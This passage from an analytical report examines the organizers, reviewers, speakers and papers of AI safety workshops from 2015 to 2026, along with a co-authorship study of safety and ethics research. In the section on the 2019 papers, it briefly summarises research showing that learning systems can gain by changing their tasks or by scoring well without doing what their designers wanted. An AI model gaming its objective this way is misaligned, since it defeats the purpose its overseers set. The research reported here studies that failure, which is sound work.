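Universities account for 12.5 out of 16 (9 + 3 + 0.5), or 78%. Companies and safety nonprofits account for 6% each, and other employers for 9%.

The result depends on which list one uses. ICML's conference programme lists only Zhang, Zhijing Jin of Toronto and Li as organizers. Universities account for 1.5 of these 3, or 50%, and companies and safety nonprofits for none. ICML allowed at most eight organizers per workshop in 2026, so some of the 16 may have joined after the proposal or may be helpers. The programme probably also shortens the list for that year's governance workshop, where it includes only Soder and Wei.

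### New and returning organizers

New members outnumbered returning ones by more than five to one. Five committees had no returning members: Next Generation of AI Safety, Safe Generative AI, the robotics workshop, Reliable ML from Unreliable Data and ICLR's Principled Design. The other nine, listed below, each had at least one.

| Committee | Members | Organized in 2015–2021 | First organized in 2022 or later | New | Carry-over |
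|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Learning Safety, 2022 | 5 | Krakovna, Song, Steinhardt | none | 2 | 60% |
| Trustworthy and Socially Responsible ML, 2022 | 6 | Bo Li | none | 5 | 17% |
| SoLaR, 2023 | 12 | David Krueger | none | 11 | 8% |
| SoLaR, 2024 | 12 | Krueger | Usman Anwar, Alan Chan, Xin Chen, Yawen Duan, Robert Kirk | 6 | 50% |
| Safe & Trustworthy Agents, 2024 | 6 | Li, Song | none | 4 | 33% |
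| Technical AI Governance, 2025 | 8 | Michael Osborne | none | 7 | 13% |
| Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models, 2025 | 18 | Mohit Bansal, Song | Yejin Choi | 15 | 17% |
| Technical AI Governance Research, 2026 | 2 listed | none | Lisa Soder | 1 | 50% |
| Trustworthy AI for Good, 2026 | 16 | Zhijing Jin | none | 15 | 6% |

Eight of the 36 people who organized workshops in 2015–2021 did so again after 2021, filling 12 committee places. Song served three times in the later period, more than anyone else. Adrian Weller, who had been on five of the eight earlier committees, is on none of the later ones. Some of the earlier organizers had moved to other subjects. At NeurIPS 2022, Anca Dragan helped organize a workshop on robot learning, and David Duvenaud helped organize one on differential equations.

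Overall, returning organizers filled 15% of places, down from 23% in 2015–2021, even though their share normally rises over time. The broad definition of safety doesn't explain the fall, because returning organizers filled only 5 of 49 places (10%) on the seven committees that meet the definition strictly.

The growth of the field is a likely reason that fewer names recurred. The eight earlier committees had 36 different people in 47 places, about what you would get by picking at random from a pool of 75. The newer committees had 112 different people in 123 places, which would take a pool of roughly 600. Organizers aren't picked at random, so these aren't estimates of how many people were available. But safety's share of main-conference papers rose steeply from 2019 to 2026, and repetition fell over a similar period, as one would expect if names recurred in the early years because organizers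 were scarce.

Newer committees were also bigger. Excluding the incomplete 2026 governance list, their median size was eight members, up from between five and six before 2022. Four had at least 12 members. If McAllister is right about long lists, some of these newcomers contributed only their names. But excluding those four committees raises the share of new names slightly, from 85% to 88%.

Teams that ran a workshop twice still kept many of the same people. NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024) lists six of the previous year's 12 organizers, or 50%, close to the 60% for the second Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. The third SoLaR falls outside the sample because it took place at COLM, a newer conference on language models (COLM, *Third Workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) 2025*, 2025). Conferences also affect whether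 teams return. At ICML in 2026, Neu and Paquette decided case by case whether to let a group repeat its workshop or give the topic to a new team.

The committee of SafeAI, the series at AAAI, hardly changed. The nine proceedings editors listed in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2022* (2022) are the same nine people who organized AISafety the previous August. One of them, Xin Cynthia Chen, appears to be the Xin Chen who joined SoLaR in 2023. If so, Chen was the first person in either sample to organize both in the SafeAI series and at a main conference.

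### Newcomers who already had ties

At least 16 of the 104 new organizers had co-written a paper at an earlier workshop in the table, based on matching names. Kevin Wei had a paper at the 2025 governance workshop and helped organize the next one. Jake Snell had a paper at SoLaR in 2023 and Francesco Croce had one at ICML's 2024 workshop, and both were organizers at ICLR in 2026.

Eleven of the 16 had written their paper with someone on the committee they later joined. Yejin Choi, Maarten Sap and Liwei Jiang had a joint paper at ICML's safety workshop in July 2024, and that December they were three of SoLaR's six new committee members. Canyu Chen, Zhaorun Chen and Jindong Gu had a joint paper with Song at the same ICML workshop, and all four were on the 18-person committee in Mexico City.

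At least four of the eight organizers on the 2025 governance committee had also each co-written a paper with another member before they ran the workshop. Lisa Soder had written papers with Siddharth Swaroop for the 2024 agents workshop, and she co-wrote interface's *Position Paper at ICML* with Anka Reuel and Ben Bucknall.

These people may have become organizers because they enjoyed taking part, as supporters of the workshops would hope. But co-authors have to know each other before they submit a paper, so the workshops can't have started these collaborations.

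Some of the other 88 newcomers may have ties that a list of workshop papers wouldn't show. Still, the newer committees don't seem to come from a single circle of people. The organizers of Safe Generative AI wrote in December 2024 that there had been "no workshop focusing on this topic in the past two years", but ICML had held Next Generation of AI Safety that July, and SoLaR met the day before their own workshop. The claim may have been routine proposal language, but their committee shared no members with either of the other two.

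### Whether companies gained share

Employers are on record for every member of five committees from 2015–2019 and four from 2022–2026. Together they give almost the same shares.

| Period | Organizers | University | Company | Safety nonprofit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019, five committees | 26 | 75% | 15% | 8% | 2% |
| 2022–2026, four committees | 33 | 71% | 18% | 6% | 5% |

A rise from 15% to 18% amounts to about one person. The share of company organizers varied far more between committees, from 0% at Reliable ML from Unreliable Data to 40% at the 2022 workshop.

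The 2024 workshop Next Generation of AI Safety could change this account of the committees, but ICML lists its nine organizers without their employers. Later records list Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford. Alex Beutel and Ian Kivlichan had a paper at the workshop with John Schulman, whom Hendrycks and colleagues had listed at OpenAI, so Beutel and Kivlichan probably worked there too. In 2025 NeurIPS described Ahmad Beirami as formerly of Google DeepMind, Meta and Electronic Arts, so he probably had a company job in 2024.

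That gives companies at least three of the nine organizers (33%), and eight (89%) if the remaining five also worked for companies in July 2024. The share was probably towards the top of that range, since most of the nine were better known for their work at companies than at universities. Adding this committee to the other four would raise companies' overall share for 2022–2026 from 15% to between 21% and 33%.

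ICLR is a closer comparison, with eight organizers in both 2019 and 2026. Four organizers worked for companies in 2019 and three in 2026, a difference too small to mean much. All four in 2019 came from DeepMind, while the three in 2026 came from Microsoft Research, Intel and IBM Research. The worry that one lab could dominate a committee therefore applies much more to 2019 than to 2026, even though the Abdallas' definition of Big Tech includes all three of the later companies.

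### Nonprofits and governments as organizers

Safety nonprofit staff organized workshops after 2021, but there is no sign that they took over from academics. On the four committees with complete records, they held two of the 33 places (Hendrycks in 2022 and Gran in 2026). They also held two places in the earlier period, both at ICML 2016.

Nonprofits and funders also kept sponsoring workshops. According to the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *International Conference on Machine Learning*, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $12,545 for the 2025 governance workshop, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative was also involved. The Cooperative AI Foundation sponsored Trustworthy AI for Good but had nobody on the workshop's committee.

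The governance workshop may have had a nonprofit organizer as well as charitable funding. A year before the workshop, Bucknall was based at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit research group, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2024). Soder's organization, interface, works on technology policy in general, so Soder counts as "other."

In a bigger change, safety nonprofits began running their own events outside the conferences' programmes. One of them, FAR.AI, held its *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025) on the two days before NeurIPS, after earlier editions in five other places. Its *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) ran alongside ICML and drew nearly 200 people, including government staff. A nonprofit that runs its own event can choose the topic and organizing team without approval from a conference's workshop chairs.

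FAR.AI's five-person committee in San Diego was more mixed than most of the conference committees. It had one member from OpenAI, one from Carnegie Mellon, one from FAR.AI and one from the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology. The fifth, Roger Grosse, was at both Anthropic and the University of Toronto. Under the usual counting rules, which split him evenly between the two, the committee was 30% company, 30% university, 20% safety nonprofit and 20% other. FAR.AI calls this a program committee, though the event consisted of talks and discussions rather than submitted papers.

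The sample has no confirmed organizer from a government institute. The most likely candidate is Carlos Mougan, who helped organize the governance workshop in July 2025. EurIPS (2025), a European conference held that December, lists Mougan at the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. If Mougan already worked there in July, an employee of a regulator helped choose the programme of a workshop on how to regulate AI.

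The UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Safety hosted a social together at NeurIPS in 2025, with a 30-minute panel on the safety of AI agents, followed by questions and drinks. A social is less formal than a workshop, and its organizers have no papers to select.

### Organizers who changed employer

Hendrycks's move from Berkeley to the Center for AI Safety had a large effect on the 2022 figures. If Hendrycks had still counted as a student, the same five-person committee would have been 60% university and 0% nonprofit, instead of 40% university and 20% nonprofit. The move also accounts for half of the nonprofit places on the four fully recorded committees.

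Steinhardt's case shows the opposite problem, because the safety committee counts miss a change that did happen. Steinhardt was at Stanford in 2016 and at Berkeley by 2021, and so counts as an academic on both the early committees and the 2022 one, but held posts at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI in between.

Krueger, who was at the Université de Montréal in 2020, had also moved to Cambridge by December 2024, when Krueger gave *Invited Talk 4* (2024) at NeurIPS. The move does not affect the shares because both employers are universities.

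The counting rules can split a person between two types of employer but not three, so they don't cover Yoshua Bengio. He was one of the eight organizers of Safe Generative AI in 2024, and by 2026 ICML listed him at the University of Montreal, the research institute Mila and LawZero, a safety nonprofit he founded. If each post counted as a third of a person, running the 2024 workshop again with the same organizers would raise its nonprofit share from zero to 4%.

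## Who reviewed the papers and who was invited to speak

A few friends can organize a workshop, but they usually need help reviewing dozens of submissions. Reviewers and speakers may therefore show a workshop's reach better than its organizers do. These roles also take much less time, so a privacy researcher who would never spend months organizing a safety workshop might still review three papers for one or give a half-hour talk.

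Being listed as a reviewer is weak evidence that someone is committed to safety research. Organizers usually match papers to reviewers by expertise, so a privacy researcher may read only privacy papers and never meet anyone who works on alignment.

### The 2019 reviewers

The reviewer list for Safe Machine Learning, the ICLR workshop of May 2019, names 44 people (Ian Goodfellow appears twice). Thirty give a university or public research institute as their affiliation, 13 give a company, and Taylan Cemgil gives both Boğaziçi University and DeepMind. None of the reviewers lists an independent safety nonprofit.

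Applying the counting rules for organizers to reviewers changes this breakdown only slightly. Chris Russell of the Alan Turing Institute and Nina Grgić-Hlača of a Max Planck institute move to "other", and Cemgil is counted half under universities and half under companies. Universities then account for 28.5 of the 44 reviewers (65%), companies for 13.5 (31%) and other employers for 2 (5%).

DeepMind employed half of the organizers but only 6.5 of the reviewers, or 15%. Adding the two reviewers from Google Brain, which had the same parent company, raises the figure to 19%. The DeepMind organizers evidently recruited most reviewers from outside their company. Three of the five people thanked for emergency reviews were organizers themselves.

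The three reviewers from OpenAI (Joshua Achiam, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving) are harder to classify. When OpenAI launched in 2015, Krakovna described it as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledged funding. In March 2019, two months before the workshop, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns. Classing OpenAI separately would lower the company share from 31% to 24%, and treating it as a safety nonprofit would also raise the nonprofit share from zero to 7%. OpenAI fits better as a company because its main activity was building AI systems.

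The reviewers' research interests are a better guide to the workshop's reach than their employers are. The table below groups the reviewers by what they were best known for at the time, though several of these classifications are matters of judgment.

| Main research area | Number | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, privacy or accountability | 12 | Barocas, Dimitrakakis, Grgić-Hlača, Honkela, Isaac, Kilbertus, Kroll, Oneto, Russell, Ustun, Varshney, Zafar |
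| Verification (proving that a system has some property) | 7 | Bunel, Dvijotham, Gowal, Huang, Wong, Wu, Xiao |
| Alignment | 11 | Achiam, Christiano, Everitt, Fisac, Gleave, Hadfield, Irving, Ramana Kumar, Leike, Milli, Shah |
| Other, mostly adversarial examples and interpretability | 14 | Adebayo, Adel, Athalye, Carlini, Cemgil, El Mhamdi, Goodfellow, Hashimoto, Hendricks, Ananya Kumar, Moosavi, Schmidt, Steinhardt, Tan |

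By this count, most of the 44 reviewers came from parts of machine learning other than alignment. Nineteen of them (43%) worked on fairness, privacy, accountability or verification. Alignment researchers made up a quarter of the list, or 30% including two borderline cases, Jacob Steinhardt and El Mahdi El Mhamdi.

The alignment researchers came from far fewer places than the others. Ten of the 11 worked at OpenAI, DeepMind or UC Berkeley, and the other, Gillian Hadfield, worked at Toronto. Berkeley has a university safety centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but the list doesn't show who belonged to it. The 12 people in the fairness group each had a different employer. The full reviewer list seems to connect the two fields, although its alignment members may well have been a close group. Alignment was a smaller specialty than fairness in 2019, so the organizers had fewer institutions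 to choose from.

### Reviewers at two other workshops

SafeAI, the series at AAAI, found its reviewers in quite different places and lists 53 program committee members for one of its later editions. EasyChair's *SafeML2020* lists 24 members for the workshop of that name, which was planned for the 2020 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

| | Safe Machine Learning, ICLR 2019 | SafeML2020 | SafeAI, later edition |
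|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 44 | 24 | 53 |
| University | 65% | 92% | 39% |
| Company | 31% | 8% | 33% |
| Safety nonprofit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other, mostly public research bodies | 5% | 0% | 28% |

Companies account for almost the same share of reviewers at ICLR and SafeAI, but the kinds of company differ. Of SafeAI's 17 reviewers with only a company affiliation, nine worked for carmakers, their suppliers or aerospace firms, including BMW, Renault, Airbus and Thales. None worked for Google, DeepMind or OpenAI. Concerns about AI developers judging research on their own products would apply to the ICLR list but hardly to SafeAI's, although carmakers also have commercial interests in safety research.

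Some of SafeAI's reviewers came from public research bodies, including NASA, the German Aerospace Center and several Fraunhofer institutes, which do applied research in Germany. The reviewers also included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Roman Yampolskiy of Louisville, both known for warning about superintelligent AI. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute was on SafeAI's steering committee but was not a reviewer.

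The ICLR and SafeAI workshops had no reviewers in common, but four of SafeML2020's reviewers, a sixth of the total, also worked on the ICLR workshop. Adam Gleave and Rohin Shah reviewed for it, and Victoria Krakovna and Adrià Garriga-Alonso helped organize it.

SafeAI also recruited reviewers from among its past participants. Nine of the 53 reviewers had spoken or had a paper at the first edition in 2019, according to the programme CSER published. They include Francesca Rossi, who gave a keynote, and Nathalie Baracaldo, who was on the team that won the best paper award. Their return could suggest that SafeAI kept newcomers involved or that it was becoming a closed group. But they made up only 17% of the reviewers, so SafeAI still found most of its reviewers elsewhere, even though its organizers hardly changed.

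### Speakers from 2015 to 2022

The 2015 NIPS symposium Algorithms Among Us had the widest range of speakers. Conn reports that its organizers wanted to bring leading machine learning researchers together with "experts outside the field". CSER's *Algorithms Among Us* lists 13 speakers and panellists apart from the organizers. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson spoke about economic issues and the lawyer Ian Kerr about legal ones, and a panel on near-term problems followed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the evening session on longer-term issues.

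NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* describes a similar aim for the 2016 workshop, to bring together researchers in security, causal inference, multi-agent systems and human–robot interaction. One of the invited speakers, Tygar (2016), came from computer security.

The 2017 workshop, Aligned Artificial Intelligence, was narrower. Its schedule, from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, lists six half-hour talks. Three were by alignment researchers: Paul Christiano of OpenAI, Owain Evans of Oxford and Jan Leike of DeepMind. The other three speakers were known for other work. Satinder Singh was an established professor of reinforcement learning, Ian Goodfellow was known for research on adversarial examples, and Gillian Hadfield was a scholar of law and economics. Hadfield's talk compared alignment to writing contracts that can't cover every situation, an idea she had developed with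 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the organizers.

NeurIPS's records list at least four speakers at the 2022 Workshop on Machine Learning Safety. Sadigh (*Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, 2022) and Krueger (*Sources of Specification Failure*) gave talks on alignment. The programme also included a *Live Panel Discussion with the Invited Speakers* (2022), and NeurIPS lists Dorsa Sadigh, Sharon Li and Bo Li as participants in its *Panel Discussion* (2022).

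The next table counts speakers by employer, using the same rules as for organizers. The 2015 count includes panellists because that event was mostly panels. "Outside alignment" means a person was best known for work on something other than alignment or the long-term risks of AI.

| Event | People | University | Company | Safety nonprofit | Other | Outside alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
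| NIPS symposium, 2015 | 13 | 8.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| NIPS, 2017 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| AAAI SafeAI, January 2019 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| ICLR, May 2019 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| NeurIPS, 2022 (known speakers) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 31 | 19 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 22 |

Company staff account for 29% of the places, about the same as their share of the ICLR reviewers. The figure counts Christiano as company staff, although his employer, OpenAI, was still a nonprofit in 2017. Two of the five members of the 2022 organizing committee worked for companies, but all four known speakers were academics.

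People from outside alignment account for 71% of the places, or 67% without the 2015 symposium. These figures depend on who counts as an outsider, because several of these people worked on problems that the workshops counted as safety. Sharon Li, for example, studied how models can recognize inputs unlike their training data. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* puts such work under monitoring, one of the workshop's four areas. Under a definition that broad, almost everyone who spoke after 2015 was a safety researcher. The most obvious exception is Cynthia Rudin at ICLR in 2019, who studied interpretable models for uses such as medicine, though interpretability was also one of that workshop's topics.

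SafeAI kept inviting people from other branches of computer science. Matthew Dwyer, one of its 2022 keynote speakers, has written more than 140 publications on program analysis, software specification and related methods, according to SafeAI. He spoke about how to tell whether tests of a neural network are thorough enough.

### Critics on the stage

Known sceptics of long-term safety research appear only at the 2015 symposium. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, had become famous for comparing worries about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. At the symposium, according to Krakovna, he changed the comparison to overpopulation on Alpha Centauri. He argued that even the best forecasters can't see more than five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Murray Shanahan, an organizer, replied that complete uncertainty after five years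 also means nobody can rule out general AI within 20 years.

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, said that reaching general AI was like crossing mountains in fog, with some peaks visible and an unknown number hidden. He and Percy Liang disagreed about interpretability. LeCun thought its main benefit was robustness, which better ways of transferring learning between tasks would provide anyway, while Liang thought researchers needed it to explain their systems to the rest of the world.

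The organizers also put both sceptics on the evening panel about research priorities, alongside Bostrom and Mallah. A closed community would be unlikely to ask people who doubted the problem to help decide what to work on. The exchanges seem to have been friendlier than the title of the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Wars* (2015) suggests. Ng said that long-term safety research wasn't his cup of tea but that someone should do it. Shane Legg of DeepMind, who was closer to the safety community than the other company researchers on the panel, called AI safety both overblown and underemphasized.

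Neil Lawrence, another panellist, wrote in *Machine Learning Futures 1* (2016) that people had received the symposium warmly but that much more was needed to connect the arguments of different fields. The next few workshops did not continue the debate in the same form, and none of the known speakers in 2017, 2019 or 2022 was there as a sceptic of safety research.

The most likely reason is that the format changed. The 2015 symposium was about whether human-level AI would arrive and what to do about it, which sceptics can say a lot about, but a technical workshop needs speakers with results to present. Organizers may also have grown tired of debating whether the subject should exist, and LeCun and Ng may have preferred to spend their time on other things.

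Later speakers did criticize safety research from within the field. At ICLR in 2019, Goodfellow encouraged researchers to study threats beyond tiny changes to an input, the usual focus of work on adversarial examples. Rudin argued that models can be interpretable without being less accurate, which challenged an assumption behind much of the 2015 debate. Krakovna reports that the panel on research priorities then took up Goodfellow's point and recommended more realistic threat models. Goodfellow was one of the panel's three members, so the recommendation may show little more than one invited speaker's influence on the day's discussions.

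The same panel called for social scientists to contribute more to formal definitions of fairness, but none of the three invited speakers was a social scientist.

The safety community's private events could be more open than its workshops. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, California. The institute's *BAI 2017* lists panels with Kate Crawford, who had argued that fears of superintelligence distracted from discrimination by existing systems, and with the philosopher Margaret Boden. Neither spoke at the NIPS workshop that December. Their absence doesn't show that the workshop's organizers were avoiding critics, since a conference lasting several days has more room for law and ethics than a one-day technical workshop.

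### Who came back

Twenty-nine people filled the 31 places in the speaker table, and only Goodfellow appeared more than once. None of the 13 speakers and panellists from 2015 spoke at the later events. The table is missing names from 2022, which could add a repeat or two. Organizers repeated more often, with 36 people filling 47 places on the main-conference committees from 2015 to 2021.

People more often came back in a different role.

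| Person | Roles at safety workshops |
|---|---|
| Ian Goodfellow | Speaker at NIPS 2017, AAAI 2019 and ICLR 2019; reviewer at ICLR 2019 |
| Paul Christiano and Jan Leike | Speakers in 2017; reviewers at ICLR 2019 |
| Gillian Hadfield | Speaker in 2017; reviewer and author at ICLR 2019 |
| Peter Eckersley | Poster at NIPS 2017; speaker at AAAI 2019 |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Organizer in 2016 and 2017; speaker at ICLR 2019 |
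| David Krueger | Organizer in 2017; author at ICLR 2019; speaker in 2022; organizer in 2023 and 2024 |
| Bo Li | Organizer in 2021; speaker and organizer (of another workshop) in 2022; organizer in 2024 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Organizer in 2024; on two ICML speaker lists in 2026 |

The three committees that invited Goodfellow had no members in common, and SafeAI's had little to do with the other two, so his invitations are weak evidence that organizers only invited people from their own small group. His 2017 talk, *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*, dealt with one of the most popular topics in machine learning at the time. Each committee probably wanted a famous speaker whose work connected safety to something its audience already cared about.

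Prior ties between speakers and organizers are easier to see among people who spoke only once. The ICLR 2019 and NeurIPS 2022 workshops had seven known invited speakers in total, and three of them had already run a workshop with someone on the committee that invited them. Hadfield-Menell had run two with Adrian Weller, who helped organize the ICLR workshop. Krueger had run the 2017 workshop with Steinhardt, and Bo Li had run one in 2021 with Dawn Song. Steinhardt and Song were both on the 2022 committee.

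Three out of seven is a lot for a field with hundreds of possible speakers. It is consistent with McAllister's account that organizers invite people they can reach before a deadline. But people who have run a workshop on a subject are also obvious choices to speak about it, and current NeurIPS and ICLR rules let them speak only at workshops they aren't organizing.

One way to separate the two explanations is to check whether speakers were also invited to events outside the safety community. Bo Li spoke at another NeurIPS workshop that year (Li, 2022, *Trustworthy Machine Learning in Autonomous Driving*). Li also helped organize TSRML, a workshop on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning at the same conference, which invited Aleksander Mądry, Milind Tambe and Nika Haghtalab, among others. None of these three is among the known speakers at the safety workshop, so organizers working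 on similar subjects did not all invite the same people.

Shared funding connects some of the others. At the Asilomar conference, Evans, Rossi, Weller, Stuart Russell and Vincent Conitzer spoke on value learning in a session for researchers who had won grants from the Future of Life Institute. Evans spoke at NIPS that December, Rossi gave a SafeAI keynote two years later, Russell reviewed for SafeAI and Weller was a frequent organizer. Some of them may have met through the institute's grants, but Russell and Rossi were already prominent in AI and would have been natural choices without the grants.

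The two explanations are hard to separate for Bengio, who would draw an audience at any workshop but is also a past organizer and the founder of LawZero. Inviting Bengio now brings in someone from the centre of the safety community, whereas in 2015 the organizers had to find famous speakers among people who were unsure about the subject or openly doubted it.

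## Whether mixed committees led to mixed research

Organizers can choose speakers and reviewers from many fields, but they can only accept papers that somebody submits. Papers are therefore a harder test of whether the workshops connected safety research to the rest of machine learning. A mixed committee could pass by attracting papers from several communities or by getting people from different communities to write together.

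### The papers at the 2019 workshop

Krakovna gives a full breakdown of the papers at Safe Machine Learning, a 2019 ICLR workshop for researchers working on near-term and long-term safety. The workshop accepted 35 papers, and about 100 people attended.

| Topic | Accepted papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | 5 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
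| Other robustness | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |

There is some evidence for both views. Thirty of the 35 papers (86%) were on near-term problems, so people from outside the alignment community did submit. But the largest group wrote about adversarial examples, already one of the most popular topics in machine learning, and most of them would probably have done that work anyway. Two of the five long-term papers had authors with earlier roles at safety workshops. David Krueger was an organizer in 2017, and Gillian Hadfield was a speaker that year.

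The reviewers don't seem to have caused the imbalance, but recruiting a varied group of them evidently wasn't enough to prevent it. Half of the near-term submissions were on adversarial examples, as were 14 of the 30 near-term papers accepted. Specialists in fairness, privacy and accountability made up 27% of the reviewers, but only 9% of the papers were on fairness and privacy.

Some of the long-term papers did mix the two kinds of research. Krueger and colleagues studied meta-learning, a standard technique in which a system learns from many tasks how to learn new ones. They showed that such a system can have an incentive to change its tasks instead of getting better at them. For example, a household robot predicting whether its owner wants coffee could wake the owner early to make the prediction easier. Ryan Carey altered familiar test environments, including the video game Video Pinball,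 so that an agent could score well without doing what the designer wanted. Both papers used ordinary machine learning tools to study an alignment problem. Krakovna gives no example of the reverse, a specialist in adversarial examples who took up alignment.

The workshop panel cautioned that solutions to near-term problems may not transfer to long-term ones, and this applies to the 14 papers on adversarial examples. A defence that works on altered images might not help stop a system from gaming its reward, so these papers may have contributed less to long-term safety than their place on the programme suggests.

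### A study of 6,442 papers

Dani Roytburg of Carnegie Mellon University and Beck Miller of Emory University used a much larger body of evidence in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, released in December 2025. They asked how often AI safety researchers co-author papers with AI ethics researchers. They use "safety" to mean mainly the control of advanced systems, deceptive behaviour and existential risk, and "ethics" to mean mainly fairness, accountability and present harms.

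They chose the papers in three steps:

1. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences. Four were general AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), five were on natural language processing, and three were on ethics or safety.
2. They kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias".
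3. A language model read each title and abstract and removed papers that were not mainly about either subject, which left 6,442.

The third step was necessary because keywords alone let in too many irrelevant papers. In a trial with 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, keywords had a false positive rate of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model did better, and two people who checked 120 of its decisions agreed with it 91% and 94% of the time.

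A paper that matched only safety keywords counts as pure safety, one that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. This produced 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. The method is a little crude, since "explainability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics one. Two papers on the same problem could get different labels because they use different words.

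Authors got labels in the same way, from all their papers together. Roytburg and Miller then linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper, and calculated homophily, the share of links that join people of the same group. If *S* is the number of links between two safety authors, *E* the number between two ethics authors and *X* the number between a safety author and an ethics author, then:

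- overall homophily is (*S* + *E*) / (*S* + *E* + *X*), which was 83.1%;
- homophily for safety is *S* / (*S* + *X*), which was 73.5%;
- homophily for ethics is *E* / (*E* + *X*), which was 68.2%.

The overall figure is higher than either group's figure because each link between the groups lowers both groups' figures but counts only once in the overall total.

### The half of authors with mixed records

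Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 2,328 (51%) had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they handled these authors in the calculation, although that choice matters a great deal. They describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who work only on safety or only on ethics, but their own definitions rule this out.

Suppose one author has written only safety papers and another only ethics papers. Any paper they write together will be classified by its keywords as safety, ethics or mixed, so at least one of them will no longer have a pure record. A link between a purely safety author and a purely ethics author is therefore impossible, so *X* would be zero and homophily would be 100%.

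The reported figure is lower, so the calculation must have put at least some authors with mixed records into the safety or ethics group, perhaps by which subject they wrote about more. The published percentages support this because they fit the three formulas exactly, as they should if every link in the calculation joined members of just two groups.

The best reading of the 83.1% is therefore that people who lean towards one subject mostly write with others who lean the same way. This is weaker than saying that specialists never mix, and half of the authors had published something touching on both subjects.

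### How much of the gap is chance

Roytburg and Miller compared their results with two kinds of random network, generating 1,000 of each. In one, they kept the links and shuffled the labels among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but changed whom the links led to. Homophily in the real network was higher than either method would produce by chance, with *p* far below 0.01.

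Neither comparison accounts for the papers that co-authors share. Suppose two authors have two papers each, one of which they wrote together. If every paper is equally likely to be on safety or ethics, whoever writes it, and an author with one of each is assigned to either group at random, the two authors will end up in the same group 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% if their labels were unrelated. Some of the measured homophily would therefore appear even if researchers ignored field when choosing collaborators. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors' labels from them. The gap would probably remain, since 83.1% is well above 62.5%, but it would be smaller.

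The study's other well-known result is that a few people connect the two fields. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics, but the results table in the published version is about authors. In that table, 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between people in the two groups pass through the 5% of authors with the most connections.

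This concentration is less striking when compared with the random networks. With shuffled labels, the same 5% carried 86.4% of the chains, and with rearranged links, the top 5% carried 77.0%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors. Almost any two groups of researchers in it would be linked largely through the same people.

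The distances between authors are a better sign of a real gap. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected if labels were random. The share was 23.6% for pairs within safety but only 15.0% for pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. Within seven links, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

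### What the study can say about workshops

The study measures how separate safety research is from ethics research, not from machine learning as a whole. A safety researcher who often co-wrote papers with specialists in computer vision or optimization could still have no links to ethics researchers.

The study could even make a successful workshop look like a failure. The 2019 organizers wanted alignment researchers to meet people from other areas, including robustness. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "AI robustness" and "adversarial testing", so if an alignment researcher and a robustness researcher met at the workshop and began writing together, their papers would probably count as links within safety. Each such link would raise homophily and make the field look more closed. Of the connections the organizers hoped for, the study would mostly detect those with fairness and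 privacy researchers, who had three of the 35 papers.

The data also contain few workshop papers. Roytburg and Miller included workshops only if the conference published their papers in its proceedings, which NeurIPS generally does not do. Only 32% of the final 6,442 papers came from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main hosts of safety workshops. Another 21% came from two ethics conferences, where one would expect ethics researchers to write with one another. The study has no data on organizers, and it starts in 2020, after the first six safety workshops and symposia at the main conferences.

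### Closer topics, separate authors

Safety and ethics papers have become more alike even though the two groups of authors mostly write separately. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers from sources including an earlier survey, labs, individual researchers and the NeurIPS ML Safety workshop.

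The researchers used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. Average similarity between ethics and safety papers rose over the years, mostly because safety papers became more like the typical ethics paper. One author also sorted the papers by hand and found that both fields studied poor benchmarks, opaque models and weak governance, though often for different reasons. On benchmarks, for instance, ethics researchers cared most about fair outcomes, and safety researchers about robustness and misuse.

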